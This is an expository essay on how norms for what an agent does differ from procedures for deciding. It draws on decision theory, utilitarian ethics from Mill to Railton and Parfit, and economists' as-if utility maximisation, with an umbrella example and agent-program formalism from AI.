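# Norms for an agent's behaviour and the computations that produce it

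## What an agent should do and how it should decide

Ethics, economics, decision theory and artificial intelligence all contain standards for how an agent ought to act. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Some standards concern only what the agent does, while others concern how it decides what to do. Whether a doctor prescribed the right drug, for example, is a question about conduct, and whether she should have gone through a checklist first is a question about method. A doctor can meet one standard without meeting the other, since she can follow a good checklist and still prescribe the wrong drug, or guess and prescribe the right one.

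A norm for what an agent should do is easily confused with a norm for how it should decide. Many decision theorists hold that rational agents maximise expected utility, which roughly means picking the option with the best average result. A common objection is that nobody could do all the calculations. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone walking to the shop for soap, who could at any moment turn round, start running or hum the national anthem. Some authors take the principle to imply that she should stop at every step and evaluate all these options. Schwarz answers that the principle only specifies which acts to choose, given the agent's beliefs and desires, and that it contains "nothing about the internal processes that lead to these choices".

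### Vocabulary

An *act* is one of the options open to the agent. Its outcome usually depends on circumstances outside the agent's control, which decision theorists call states. Leonard Savage, whose theory of 1954 made this format standard, treated an act as a function from states to outcomes, as Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*. A *credence* is the agent's degree of belief in a state, from 0 (certain that it does not obtain) to 1 (certain that it does). A utility is a number for how strongly the agent wants an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act $A$ is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each weighted by the credence in the state that would bring it about:

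$$EU(A) = Cr(S_1)\cdot U(O_1) + \dots + Cr(S_n)\cdot U(O_n)$$

(The weights become contentious when the act is itself evidence about the state. Umbrellas, the example below, do not raise that problem.)

The terms for the inside of the agent come from computer science. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call whatever the agent takes in at an instant a percept. The *agent function*, or policy, maps everything the agent has perceived so far to what it does now. It is like a very large table with a row for each possible history of percepts. The table is infinite unless something limits the length of those histories, and an experimenter could in principle fill it in from outside by trying every sequence and recording the response (*Agents and environment*, UFC lecture notes, 2018). The *agent program* is the code that produces this function on a particular machine.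 It takes a percept, updates its internal state and returns an act. A *decision procedure* is the series of steps an agent follows to choose an act, whether in a head or in code.

A *norm on behaviour* is a standard for judging what an agent does, regardless of how the agent decided to do it. Moral philosophers call a claim about what makes an act right a criterion of rightness. "Maximise expected utility" can express a norm on behaviour if we read it as a way of ranking acts, or a decision procedure if we read it as an instruction to calculate expected utilities.

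### Many programs, one function

Russell and Subramanian write $Agent(l, M)$ for the function that a program $l$ implements on a machine $M$. Each program has exactly one such function. The reverse does not hold: add to a program an instruction whose result nothing else uses, and the program is different while the function stays the same, provided the machine still finishes in time. They then define the value of a program in an environment $E$ by way of its function:

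$$V(l, M, E) = V(Agent(l, M), E) = U(\textit{effects}(Agent(l, M), E))$$

Here $\textit{effects}(f, E)$ is the history of the world that results when an agent with function $f$ acts in $E$, and $U$ is the utility that whoever is designing or judging the agent assigns to that history. The agent may or may not contain a representation of $U$.

If a norm ranks programs only by the functions they implement, then all programs that implement the same function have the same value. The norm therefore can't be used to choose between programs that produce the same behaviour through different computations.

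The formula also has a second gap. The history depends only on what $f$ does after the percepts that $E$ delivers, so the formula doesn't constrain what $f$ does after any others. If a designer averages over a range of environments, weighted by their probabilities, a percept history that arises in none of them doesn't affect the average, so two agents can respond to it very differently and still get the same score.

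Russell and Subramanian deliberately judge an agent first by its behaviour, and leave open whether any thinking lies behind it. Planning and reasoning are then justified because they help the agent find the right thing to do. The definition also leaves room for researchers who believe that systems can do the right thing without planning or reasoning.

### The umbrella

Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, uses a standard example, the choice of whether to carry an umbrella, to introduce the decision matrix, which has acts as rows and states as columns. In a simple numerical version, carrying an umbrella lowers utility by 1 whatever the weather, and getting wet lowers it by 5.

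| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | −1 | −1 |
| Leave at home | −5 | 0 |

If $p$ is the agent's credence in rain, the expected utility is −1 for carrying and $-5p$ for leaving. Carrying is therefore better when $p > 0.2$.

Suppose the forecast arrives each morning as a whole percentage and the agent believes it. One program that satisfies the norm is a lookup table with 101 entries, one for each forecast from 0 to 100 per cent. Another is the one-line rule "carry the umbrella if the forecast is above 20 per cent". A third calculates both expected utilities each morning and picks the act with the larger one, leaving the umbrella at home if they tie. All three return the same act for every forecast, so anyone who judged them by their behaviour alone would have to rate them equal.

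Now the owner starts a job that requires a good suit, and the cost of getting wet rises to 10. Carrying the umbrella is better when $10p > 1$, so the threshold drops to 0.1. On a morning with a 15 per cent forecast, leaving the umbrella has an expected cost of 1.5, against 1 for carrying it. An owner who follows the table or the rule still leaves it at home, while one who follows the calculating program carries it, if the program takes the new cost as an input. The ten table entries from 11 to 20 per cent are now wrong. The rule contains only one wrong number, which someone could quickly correct if they remembered that 0.2 came from dividing 1 by 5, but the rule doesn't record that.

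The best choice can depend on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an example about whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. The utilities are 10 for staying dry without the umbrella, 5 for staying dry with it and 0 for getting wet. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. A program that stores only verdicts loses the information about size.

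The third program succeeded because its output depended on the cost, not because it calculated. A program that calculated with the old cost of 5 written into its code would have failed along with the others. A big enough table would have succeeded, though it would need 10,100 entries to cover a hundred possible costs. If an agent can perceive information about the cost, the three programs have different agent functions, which agree on the percepts that occurred in the original problem.

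### Speed, memory and the price of thinking

Whether a norm on behaviour covers speed depends on how finely it describes behaviour. The umbrella norm ranks "carry" and "leave" regardless of how long the agent stood in the hall. Russell and Subramanian's finer-grained agent function gives an output at every time step, which is a null action while the agent is still thinking, so a slow program and a fast one have different functions even if they reach the same answer. In their example of tournament chess, a program that searches the game tree to the end will find the right move, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on the clock.

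Memory is different, because it affects behaviour only when there is too little of it. Schwarz imagines a robot with credences and utilities concerning 50 logically independent propositions, which he calls an absurdly small number. Without further assumptions, the robot has to store a credence and a utility for each of the $2^{50}$ (about 1.1 quadrillion) combinations of true and false. For many norms, then, no program on a given machine can implement the ideal agent function. Russell and Subramanian call a function feasible if some program on the machine implements it, and they propose looking for the best program the machine can run (bounded optimality) instead of the best function anyone can define.

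Thinking also takes effort, so an agent who worked out expected utilities before every act would fail to maximise expected utility. Schwarz sets this as an exercise in which an agent can turn left, turn right, or sit down, compute which turn is better and then take it. If computing has any disutility, one of the two immediate turns generally has a higher expected utility than computing first. In the umbrella case with the original figures and a 30 per cent forecast, carrying the umbrella has a disutility of 1, while doing the sum and then carrying it has a disutility of 1 plus that of the effort.

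However, the argument makes the idealising assumption that the agent's credences already settle which turn is better. Agents who fit the standard model are certain of everything their evidence entails, so they learn nothing by calculating. Real people do learn from calculations, which can therefore be worth the time and effort. For example, someone offered £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds will probably fail, although the answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic she already accepts.

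Schwarz suggests that real people might satisfy the norm without constant calculation, because habits, plans and even obedience to orders can reliably lead to the act with the highest expected utility, especially in people who attach some value to keeping their habits and plans. But if brushing one's teeth maximises utility partly because one values keeping the habit, the norm rules out less than it first appeared to. Thoma describes a general form of this worry, which is that theorists who may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like can redescribe almost any pattern of choice as consistent.

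### Three contrasts

Part of the confusion about these matters comes from running together contrasts that are independent of one another.

Hansson defines a normative decision theory as one about how people should decide in order to be rational, and a descriptive theory as one about how they do decide. A descriptive theory fails if there is a decision problem in which most subjects contradict it. A normative theory fails, in Hansson's strict sense, if there is a decision problem in which nobody who complied with it could be rational. A survey of commuters who leave their umbrellas at home when the chance of rain is 30 per cent therefore bears directly only on a descriptive theory. In practice theorists blur the distinction, plausibly because, as Hansson suggests, they tend to share the convictions of their experimental subjects. Whenever most subjects depart from a theory, some theorist will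 claim that it is wrong as a norm too.

*Act and policy.* One can evaluate a single act, such as carrying the umbrella today, or a whole policy, which assigns an act to each forecast. With umbrellas the choice makes no difference, because the best policy consists of the best act for each forecast. It can make a difference when others respond to the policy. A shopkeeper who prosecutes every petty theft may lose money on each prosecution but still gain overall, because thieves have heard about her and go elsewhere. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, turns to policies for a different reason. He argues that classical decision theory gives wrong answers when applied to ordinary actions that an agent may be unable to perform, or even to try to perform. His remedy is equivalent to applying the theory to "conditional policies" instead.

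Thoma distinguishes using expected utility theory to judge an action from using it to decide what to do. An action can be rational by the theory even if the agent never consulted it. The theory could be a good norm for judging actions but a bad guide to making decisions if most people are poor at calculating expected utilities and do better with simple rules of thumb. She traces the contrast to the economist Herbert Simon, who distinguished substantive from procedural rationality, and before him to Max Weber.

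The distinction between descriptive and normative claims is independent of the distinction between claims about process and claims about output. "People do not calculate expected utilities" is a descriptive claim about process. It does not directly imply that people should or should not choose the acts with the highest expected utility, which is a normative question about output. One can accept both that people do not calculate expected utilities and that they should choose those acts, and add a normative claim about process, such as that schools should teach rules of thumb.

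In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez argues that a norm on an agent's output cannot stand apart from the process that produces it. He holds that we ought to bring our judgements of probability and value into line with the axioms of decision theory only because we deliberate on the basis of those judgements. A theory that could not guide deliberation would therefore have no authority to assess anybody. Buchak (2009), reviewing the book, replies that Bermúdez's own notion of assessment also covers whether the agent set the problem up properly, for example whether he noticed all the acts open to him. On Bermúdez's account, the agent cannot use decision theory to deliberate about the set-up, so the authority to assess it must come from somewhere else. Buchak finds it more compelling that a theory can be normative without being useful as a guide, though she allows that one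 could instead judge agents only on what they do with the facts available to them and accept a weaker kind of norm.

Buchak's reply shows that a norm can assess behaviour that it cannot guide, but not that a norm could do without guidance altogether. If nobody could ever use a standard, even to choose a habit or design a machine, it would be strange to call it a standard for what an agent should do. We still need to ask what any norm on behaviour leaves open about the computations inside the agent, and what would make those computations matter anyway.

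## Utilitarian ethics from 1861: standards and methods of decision

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, counting everyone it affects. It is the best-known form of consequentialism, which judges acts by how much good they bring about, whatever that good is. Critics have long complained that nobody could live by utilitarianism. They say that there is no time to work out how each act will affect the general happiness, and that a person who was always thinking about humanity would be cold towards the people around them. Utilitarians developed the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure largely in answer to these complaints.

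In 1861 John Stuart Mill answered two objections to utilitarianism. The first was that it is too demanding to require people always to act for the good of society. Mill thought these critics had confused the rule of action with the motive for following it. A man who saves someone from drowning does what is right whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward, and Mill reckoned that people do ninety-nine hundredths of what they do from motives other than duty. The second objection was that people have no time to calculate the effects of an action before taking it. Mill replied that humanity has had its whole past to learn what theft and murder lead to. People can rely on ordinary moral rules, which record what was learned, just as sailors go to sea with the Nautical Almanac already calculated. Mill wanted people to apply the principle of utility directly when two such rules conflict, and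 he expected philosophers to improve the rules over time.

A person's motive and method of decision are independent of each other. A civil servant could spend all day calculating effects on the general happiness purely for her salary, and someone who wants only other people's happiness might never calculate anything.

A clergyman soon put a counterexample to Mill's claim about motives: a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill answered that the tyrant is doing a different act, of which the rescue is only the first step. That seems right, but a bystander would see the same rescue whether or not the rescuer planned torture. If the tyrant's plan is part of what he does, then a norm on behaviour already covers some of what goes on inside him.

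In *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874, quoted here from the 1907 edition), Sidgwick argued more generally that "the end which gives the criterion of rightness" need not be the end at which people consciously aim. If experience shows that people produce more happiness when they often act from motives other than universal benevolence, utilitarians should prefer those motives. This goes further than Mill's remark about the drowning man because it judges motives themselves by the happiness they produce. Sidgwick separately asked which method of deciding utilitarians should use in practice. The most obvious candidate was to compare all the foreseeable pleasures and pains of every alternative each time.

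### Bales on what a theory is for

By the 1960s the complaint about time had grown into several related arguments against act utilitarianism, which applies the test of utility to each act. Rule utilitarianism applies the test to rules, then judges acts by those rules. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that critics who make these arguments confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. A Polish version of the paper, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), goes through the arguments one at a time.

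The mildest argument against calculating before each act is that someone who sits down beside a drowning man to compare the benefits of helping and not helping has in effect chosen not to help. A stronger argument is that calculating leads to a regress. Suppose an agent must do A or B. Calculating which is better is itself an act, C, so a consistent act utilitarian should first ask whether to do A, B or C. Asking that is a further act, D, and so on. Utilitarians usually answered that people can rely on rules of thumb, such as keeping promises. Their critics replied that the agent must still decide in each case whether to trust the rule or calculate afresh, which restarts the regress.

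Richard Brandt gave another argument. He imagined a Frenchman living in England during the war, when the government has asked everyone to save fuel by keeping their rooms at no more than 50°F. The Frenchman would prefer 70°F. He reasons that most of the English will comply, in which case a little extra gas won't affect the war and he will be warmer. If they don't comply, the war is lost anyway, and he may as well be warm. So he turns up the heating. Brandt objected that if everybody reasoned like this, the war would be lost.

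Bales goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks what makes pious things pious and refuses to accept a list of examples. An account of right-making characteristics answers that kind of question about right acts. It gives the Frenchman a correct answer, which is that he may heat his room if and only if nothing else he could do would have better results. He can fairly complain that this is no use to him, because he wants a way to find out, from what he knows now, which act would have the best results. In the extreme case, the claim that an act is right if and only if it has the property of rightness is true, but nobody could use it to decide anything.

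Brandt's argument can be read as an attack on the procedure of estimating consequences or as an attack on the criterion. It may well succeed against the procedure, since a nation whose people all decided this way could lose its war, but the criterion could still be true. Bales says the argument from everyone's reasoning fails against the criterion, because it cannot be true both that everybody burns extra gas and that the war effort doesn't suffer.

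This reply seems to treat the second half of the Frenchman's reasoning too quickly. Once enough people are burning gas to lose the war, each of them can truthfully say that his own share makes no difference. The criterion then seems to permit every one of these acts, although together they are a disaster. Bales concedes that the criterion has a serious gap if it excuses the Frenchman. The distinction between criterion and procedure protects utilitarianism from complaints about calculation, but not from complaints about the criterion's verdicts.

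### A hundred choices

A procedure that leads to more mistakes can still be better by a given criterion. Suppose someone faces 100 choices, and in each of them the right act is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. If she calculates every time, she finds the right act in 95 cases, but each calculation takes time and effort worth 2, so her total is 750. If she follows a simple rule that takes no time or effort to apply, she picks the right act in only 85 cases, but her total is 850.

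$$95 \times 10 - 100 \times 2 = 750 \qquad\qquad 85 \times 10 = 850$$

By the utilitarian standard she should follow the rule. The rule comes out ahead whenever a calculation costs more than 1, because the extra 10 right acts are worth 100 and she has to pay for 100 calculations to get them. (What computation costs in general, and what a machine should do about it, is a topic for cognitive science and AI.)

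The same standard still counts her 15 errors as wrong acts, even though she was following the best procedure. In each of those cases she could have done something else that was worth 10, and what makes an act right is that nothing better was available. Telling her to follow the rule except when it gives the wrong answer doesn't help, because she doesn't know which cases those are.

The errors count as wrong acts only if acts are judged by their actual results. On another view, an act is right if it has the highest expected value given what the agent knows. If she knows only how reliable the two methods are, following the rule has an expected value of 8.5 on each occasion and calculating has one of 9.5 − 2 = 7.5. She therefore acts rightly all 100 times by following the rule, including the 15 times it turns out badly.

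A mixed procedure might do better than either the rule or calculation alone. Suppose she can recognise, without extra effort, 20 hard cases that include every case the rule gets wrong, and that calculating gives the right answer in 19 of them.

| Procedure | Right acts | Cost of calculating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate every time | 95 | 200 | 750 |
| Always follow the rule | 85 | 0 | 850 |
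| Calculate only in the 20 hard cases | 99 | 40 | 950 |

This is roughly the division of labour Mill had in mind. But if sorting the cases subtracts 1 per choice, the mixed procedure drops to 850 and has no advantage over the plain rule. Hooker argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules. Whether they should depends on numbers like these, which nobody has measured very precisely in real life.

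### The sophisticated consequentialist

*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of consequentialism. Subjective consequentialism is the view that whenever people face a choice, they should try to determine which act would most promote the good, and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism is the view that an act is right if it would in fact most promote the good, however the agent arrives at it. Railton's well-known "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to leading an objectively consequentialist life but not to any particular way of making decisions.

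Railton introduces the idea with a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A professional tells him to care more about the play, so he works at that, and he wins more. He hasn't deceived himself, because he still wants to win and would have stopped if his results had got worse. Railton's other cases include a timid employee who will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for a raise, and a tightrope walker who must not reflect on the value of concentration. In these cases deliberation interferes with the act, so calculating faster or more accurately might not help the agent.

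The regress about deliberation has a similar answer. A person who had to decide how long to deliberate, and how long to spend on deciding that, would never begin. But people don't have to settle this by deliberating, because they can acquire standing habits of giving more time to important decisions and less to trivial ones. Whether it is right to cultivate such a habit depends on its results. Someone who has trained himself to help at once in an emergency will sometimes do harm that a moment's thought would have prevented. Railton thinks it can still be right to develop the habit, but he still calls the harmful act wrong.

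R. M. Hare had proposed something similar in 1981 with his two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned. At the critical level, when they have time and are calm, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) classes both Hare and Railton as indirect utilitarians.

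Railton's main example is a husband, Juan. Asked why he does so much for his wife Linda when other people need help more, Juan says that he loves her, and also that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs. He doesn't look after her in order to improve the world, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life morally indefensible. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition on his motives. A husband who would stay devoted no matter what may behave identically to Juan for forty years, as long as the question of whether their way of life is defensible never comes up.

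Cocking and Oakley (1995) think this hidden difference is the problem. They argue that the conditions under which a person would give up a relationship are part of what makes it the kind of relationship it is. If Juan's friendships are subject to a consequentialist condition, then moving the theory from his motives to his background dispositions hasn't removed the problem. Railton answers that critics need to show that this sort of contingency would actually damage the relationship, and he notes that moral character is often part of people's commitments to each other anyway. His demand is fair, but it is decisive only for someone who already thinks the value of a friendship lies in how it goes. *The Alienation Objection* describes a different reply, that a utilitarian's motivation can include direct concern for particular people, so no second set of motives is necessary.

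Railton also uses "thick" descriptions of acts, on which the agent's intention may be part of the act. Saying sorry and meaning it is then a different act from merely saying it. So even objective consequentialism, in his version, isn't purely a norm on outward behaviour.

### Rational irrationality

In the example of the hundred choices, calculating did worse because it used resources and was sometimes wrong. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes cases in which a problem would remain even if calculating used no resources and was never wrong. He first challenges the Self-interest Theory of rationality, or S, according to which each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his life go as well as possible for him. Parfit calls someone "never self-denying" if he never does what he believes will be worse for him. S is indirectly self-defeating for a person if being never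 self-denying makes his life go worse.

In a hypothetical case, a driver's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. A stranger stops, and the driver promises him a large reward for a lift home. The driver never acts against his own interests, and once he is home, paying would be worse for him. He also can't lie convincingly, so the stranger doesn't believe the promise and leaves him there. The driver has made no mistake in calculation, and none of his other options would have been better for him. He spends the night in the desert because he is disposed not to pay later and the stranger can tell.

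Parfit says the driver can't simply decide to keep his promise to pay, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. The driver knows that paying will be worse for him when the time comes, and that he never does what is worse for him.

Another of Parfit's cases draws on Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open a safe full of gold, threatening to shoot his children one by one unless he gets the gold within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he is serious. The man drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He is soon reeling about the room, saying that he loves his children and therefore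 asking the robber to kill them. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

Drinking the drug was rational on any plausible theory, but what the man does under its influence is irrational. Parfit accepts this and calls it "rational irrationality". The case refutes a principle many people find natural, that acting on a motive can't be irrational if it is rational to acquire the motive and irrational to get rid of it. The man has every reason to stay mad while the robber is in the house, but his actions are still irrational.

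Parfit argues that S does not condemn itself by recommending such things. S gives people the aim of a life that goes well, and being rational is not a further aim. If never being self-denying makes someone's life worse, S implies that he should change if he can. Parfit compares S to a doctor who advises a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient dies because he ignores this advice, it would be odd to blame the doctor.

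### Theories that recommend disbelief in themselves

A theory is self-effacing if, by its own standard, people should not consult it when making decisions. In the mild version, people still believe the theory but seldom use it, like the rule-follower with her hundred choices. In the extreme version, they shouldn't even believe it. Parfit imagines that cheap and accurate lie detectors have made everyone transparent. Nobody would then make agreements with people known never to act against their own interests, so it would be in each person's interest to become trustworthy. Suppose also that people can become trustworthy only by believing that it is rational to keep promises even when this is worse for them. S then implies that they should make themselves believe this, perhaps by paying hypnotists, who would also have to make them forget the visit.

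Even if S is self-effacing, it does not follow that S is false, or that it is rational to keep promises that are against one's own interest. Parfit compares the case to a person who learns that he is fatally ill and pays a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy. The belief may do him good, but he is still dying. Calling a theory self-effacing is a claim about the effects of believing it, not about whether it is correct about what is right or rational. The claim even relies on the theory, because the effects are bad by the theory's own standard. Someone who rejected S would therefore lose the reason S had given him to have a hypnotist change his beliefs.

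Railton makes the same point about ethics. He imagines an all-knowing demon who terribly punishes humanity to the extent that people fail to follow a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have good reason to convert to Kantianism, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton says this would bear on when people should accept consequentialism, not on whether it is true.

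Bernard Williams thought that consequentialism was in grave trouble if achieving the best consequences might require people to stop believing in it. John Rawls and others have held that moral principles must meet a condition of publicity, roughly that people could always recognise the true theory and teach it openly without violating it. Railton replies that this condition begs the question, because it would exempt adopting and teaching a theory from assessment by their consequences. He also responds to the worry that a secret morality invites some people to manipulate others, arguing that no decision procedure can guarantee that its wide adoption would never lead to abuse.

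The reply shows that a consequentialist has no reason of her own to accept the publicity condition as a test of truth. It won't persuade anyone who thinks that moral principles are by nature ones that people can defend to one another, and Railton admits that the question deserves a fuller discussion than he gives it. But very little of what utilitarians have recommended needs secrecy. Mill published his advice, Juan tells his friend exactly how his marriage fits his principles, and the rule-follower can look at the arithmetic whenever she likes. Secrecy is necessary only where knowing the theory does harm that people can't avoid by relying on it less.

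### The demand for guidance

Another objection is that a moral theory should help people decide what to do, and a criterion that nobody can apply doesn't help. The standard reply is that act utilitarianism can be purely an account of what makes acts right, so its failings as a decision procedure are irrelevant. Frazier (1994), in *Act Utilitarianism and Decision Procedures*, judges this reply effective, "even if somewhat unappealing".

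This reply is effective against the charge that the theory is false, but a utilitarian who recommends a procedure still needs to know something about which acts are right. The figures of 95 and 85 per cent came from counting right acts, which somebody must be able to do, if only roughly and afterwards. Without any way to tell whether an act had good results, nobody could tell whether following rules works better than calculating. Railton accepts that the choice of procedure is a difficult empirical question. Mill, in appealing to the experience of the species, in effect claims that people have already gathered much of the evidence.

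Some utilitarians try to make the criterion more usable by replacing actual utility with expected utility, which removes the need to foresee the future. But nobody has time to work out expected utilities before every act, so the new criterion also needs a separate decision procedure.

So a weaker demand for guidance remains. A criterion has to make a difference to something, such as the habits people train or the rules they teach their children, but people need not consult it when they choose. An objector who wants more has to explain why guidance must come at the moment of action. Railton would answer that recommending one mode of decision regardless of its results contradicts the consequentialist criterion.

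### Judging acts, motives and procedures directly

If a utilitarian can assess acts and procedures separately, it seems they can assess other things too. In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Adams (1976) points out that act utilitarians apply the test of utility to acts, while rule utilitarians apply it to roles, practices and types of action. Jeremy Bentham had applied it to motives, which he called good or bad only because of their effects. Adams contrasts this with the view that the perfect motive is an all-controlling desire to maximise utility. People who hold that view haven't tested any motive for its utility, and the desire to maximise might do badly on that test.

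Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave the name "global consequentialism" to the view that the test applies directly to everything. The best act is the available act with the best consequences, and the same goes for motives, rules and decision procedures. None of these verdicts is derived from another. Parfit similarly says that S covers people's emotions, beliefs, abilities and even hair colour, wherever they can change them.

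Rule utilitarians, by contrast, pick the best rules and call acts right because they conform to those rules. If the rule is among the best ones, the 15 errors in the hundred choices would then be right acts. Railton objects that a theory of this kind could require people to follow the best rules even where others don't accept them and the results are devastating. He also refuses to say that an act is right because it stems from the best traits. A global consequentialist can agree with him on both points and still praise the rule and the trait.

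The verdicts conflict because the agent ought to use the best procedure and also perform the best act each time, and she can't do both. Parfit discusses this problem through Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. The desire makes her work rewarding and her life better overall, but it also drives her to overwork until she collapses into depression. In her view, the overwork is irrational, but losing the desire that causes it would be irrational too. If "ought" implies "can", it seems that the two can't both be irrational. Kate replies that she could, in the relevant sense, have worked less, since only her own desires stopped her. But she couldn't have had the best desires and never acted against her interests. She therefore calls some of her acts irrational, but not herself. Mill had similarly distinguished judging acts from judging the people who do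 them.

One could avoid the conflict by judging each act by the disposition that produces it. David Gauthier thought that rational agents maximise their own expected utility, but argued that they must act morally even when they know it will be worse for them. Parfit (2001) returned to the dispute in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* because his first attempt at a refutation had not convinced Gauthier. William MacAskill later used the distinction between acts and procedures to argue against functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed. Anyone who holds that a rational disposition makes every act that flows from it rational has to accept that the man in Parfit's robbery example was acting rationally when he begged the robber to kill his children.

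## Economics from 1944: choice as if maximising utility

Mill and Sidgwick needed amounts of happiness that they could compare and add. In the first half of the twentieth century, economists were trying to do without such quantities and describe consumers only by how they rank their options. Expected utility, which Daniel Bernoulli had used in 1738, is an average, so it requires more than a ranking. Few economists adopted it until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from axioms about preference in their 1944 book on game theory (they added the proof in the 1947 edition).

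### From preferences to numbers

The axioms concern lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman’s Risky Methodology*, gives a typical modern version:

- *Ordering.* The agent can rank any two lotteries, possibly as equally good, and her rankings are transitive. If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
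- *Continuity.* If she ranks B between A and C, there is some probability at which she is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields A with that probability and C otherwise.
- *Independence.* If she likes A at least as much as B, she also likes a gamble between A and C at least as much as a gamble between B and C with the same odds.

Independence is the most controversial of these. Paul Samuelson defended it in 1952 with an argument about coin flips. Suppose you must pick one of two gambles. On heads, one gives you A and the other gives you B, and on tails both give you C. If the coin lands tails, you won't care which gamble you picked, so you can ignore tails and choose as you would between A and B.

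To see how the axioms produce numbers, suppose the best prize is £100, with a utility of 1, and the worst is nothing, with a utility of 0. By continuity, some chance of £100 is exactly as good to the agent as £40 for certain. If that chance is 60 per cent, her utility for £40 is 0.6. Suppose she is then offered a coin flip for £40 or nothing. By independence, replacing the £40 with a 60 per cent chance of £100 would leave her equally happy, so the coin flip is as good as a 30 per cent chance of £100. She will therefore prefer a 35 per cent chance of £100 to the coin flip. The same substitution converts any lottery into some chance of the best prize, and that chance equals the lottery's expected utility. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, as are the zero point and the size of a degree on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

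This is a representation theorem: if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as she does. It doesn't follow that she calculates anything. In the example, an economist arrived at 0.6 by offering her choices, and she may have made them by gut feeling. (Some arguments that advanced AI systems will maximise utility start from theorems of this kind.)

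People's preferences need not satisfy the axioms. Maurice Allais challenged the axioms almost immediately, and Camerer (1998), in *Bounded Rationality in Individual Decision Making*, dates the first doubts about expected utility to Allais's paradoxes of 1952. In the best known, many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. Both problems offer a choice between an 11 per cent chance of £1 million and a 10 per cent chance of £5 million. The remaining 89 per cent chance brings £1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second, whichever option people choose. Independence therefore requires them to choose the same way in both problems, and no utility function fits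 those who don't. According to Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, expected utility remains economists' leading model despite evidence that people systematically depart from it.

### Savage's probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, but a farmer deciding when to harvest has to judge the chance of rain. In 1954 Savage showed how to derive probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. Suppose someone would rather win £10 if it rains than £10 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 30 of them red. She then treats rain as more than 30 per cent likely. If she would rather bet on the bag once 50 of the balls are red, she treats rain as less than 50 per cent likely. Further comparisons can narrow the range.

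Savage's axioms ensure that such comparisons are consistent with one another. One requires, roughly, that replacing a worse outcome with a better one in any state improves an act. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy the axioms, there is exactly one probability function $P$ that can be combined with some utility function so that ranking acts by expected utility matches the agent's preferences. He assumed infinitely many states, but others later proved similar results for finitely many.

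Savage was mainly interested in how people should decide. He described his project as an extension of logic to uncertain situations, and remarked that formal reasoning presumably plays no part in the decisions of animals. But he allowed that the theory could also be used to predict behaviour roughly.

Philosophers have since used these theorems both to say what degrees of belief and utilities are and to justify the rules that people should have probabilistic beliefs and maximise expected utility. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg describe the theorems as the usual basis for both, but think they succeed at neither. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists seldom distinguish justifying claims about rational belief and desire from measuring belief and desire. The £40 example is a measurement,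 and it gives the agent no reason to obey the axioms if she doesn't already want to.

### Billiard players and shopkeepers

In 1948 Savage and Milton Friedman used expected utility to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed a utility curve for wealth that bends one way over some ranges and the other way over others. They expected readers to object that nobody consults "a wiggly utility curve" before gambling. They replied that people behave *as if* they had calculated and compared expected utilities, and that the only test of this hypothesis is whether it predicts people's decisions accurately enough.

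They compared the gambler to an expert billiard player. One could predict his shots very well by supposing that he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, judged the angles exactly and calculated instantly. Nobody thinks he does this, but he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't somehow achieve much the same result. Friedman repeated the example in his 1953 essay on the methodology of economics and added that a player asked how he does it may say that he "just figures it out" and then rub a rabbit's foot to make sure.

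The essay extends the argument to firms, which Friedman thought behave as if they knew their costs and demand and were maximising their expected returns. Firms whose habits happen to produce such behaviour prosper and expand, while the others lose money and tend to disappear. Economists have argued ever since about how to interpret the essay and whether it helped economics. A later collection devoted to the essay borrows its title, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*.

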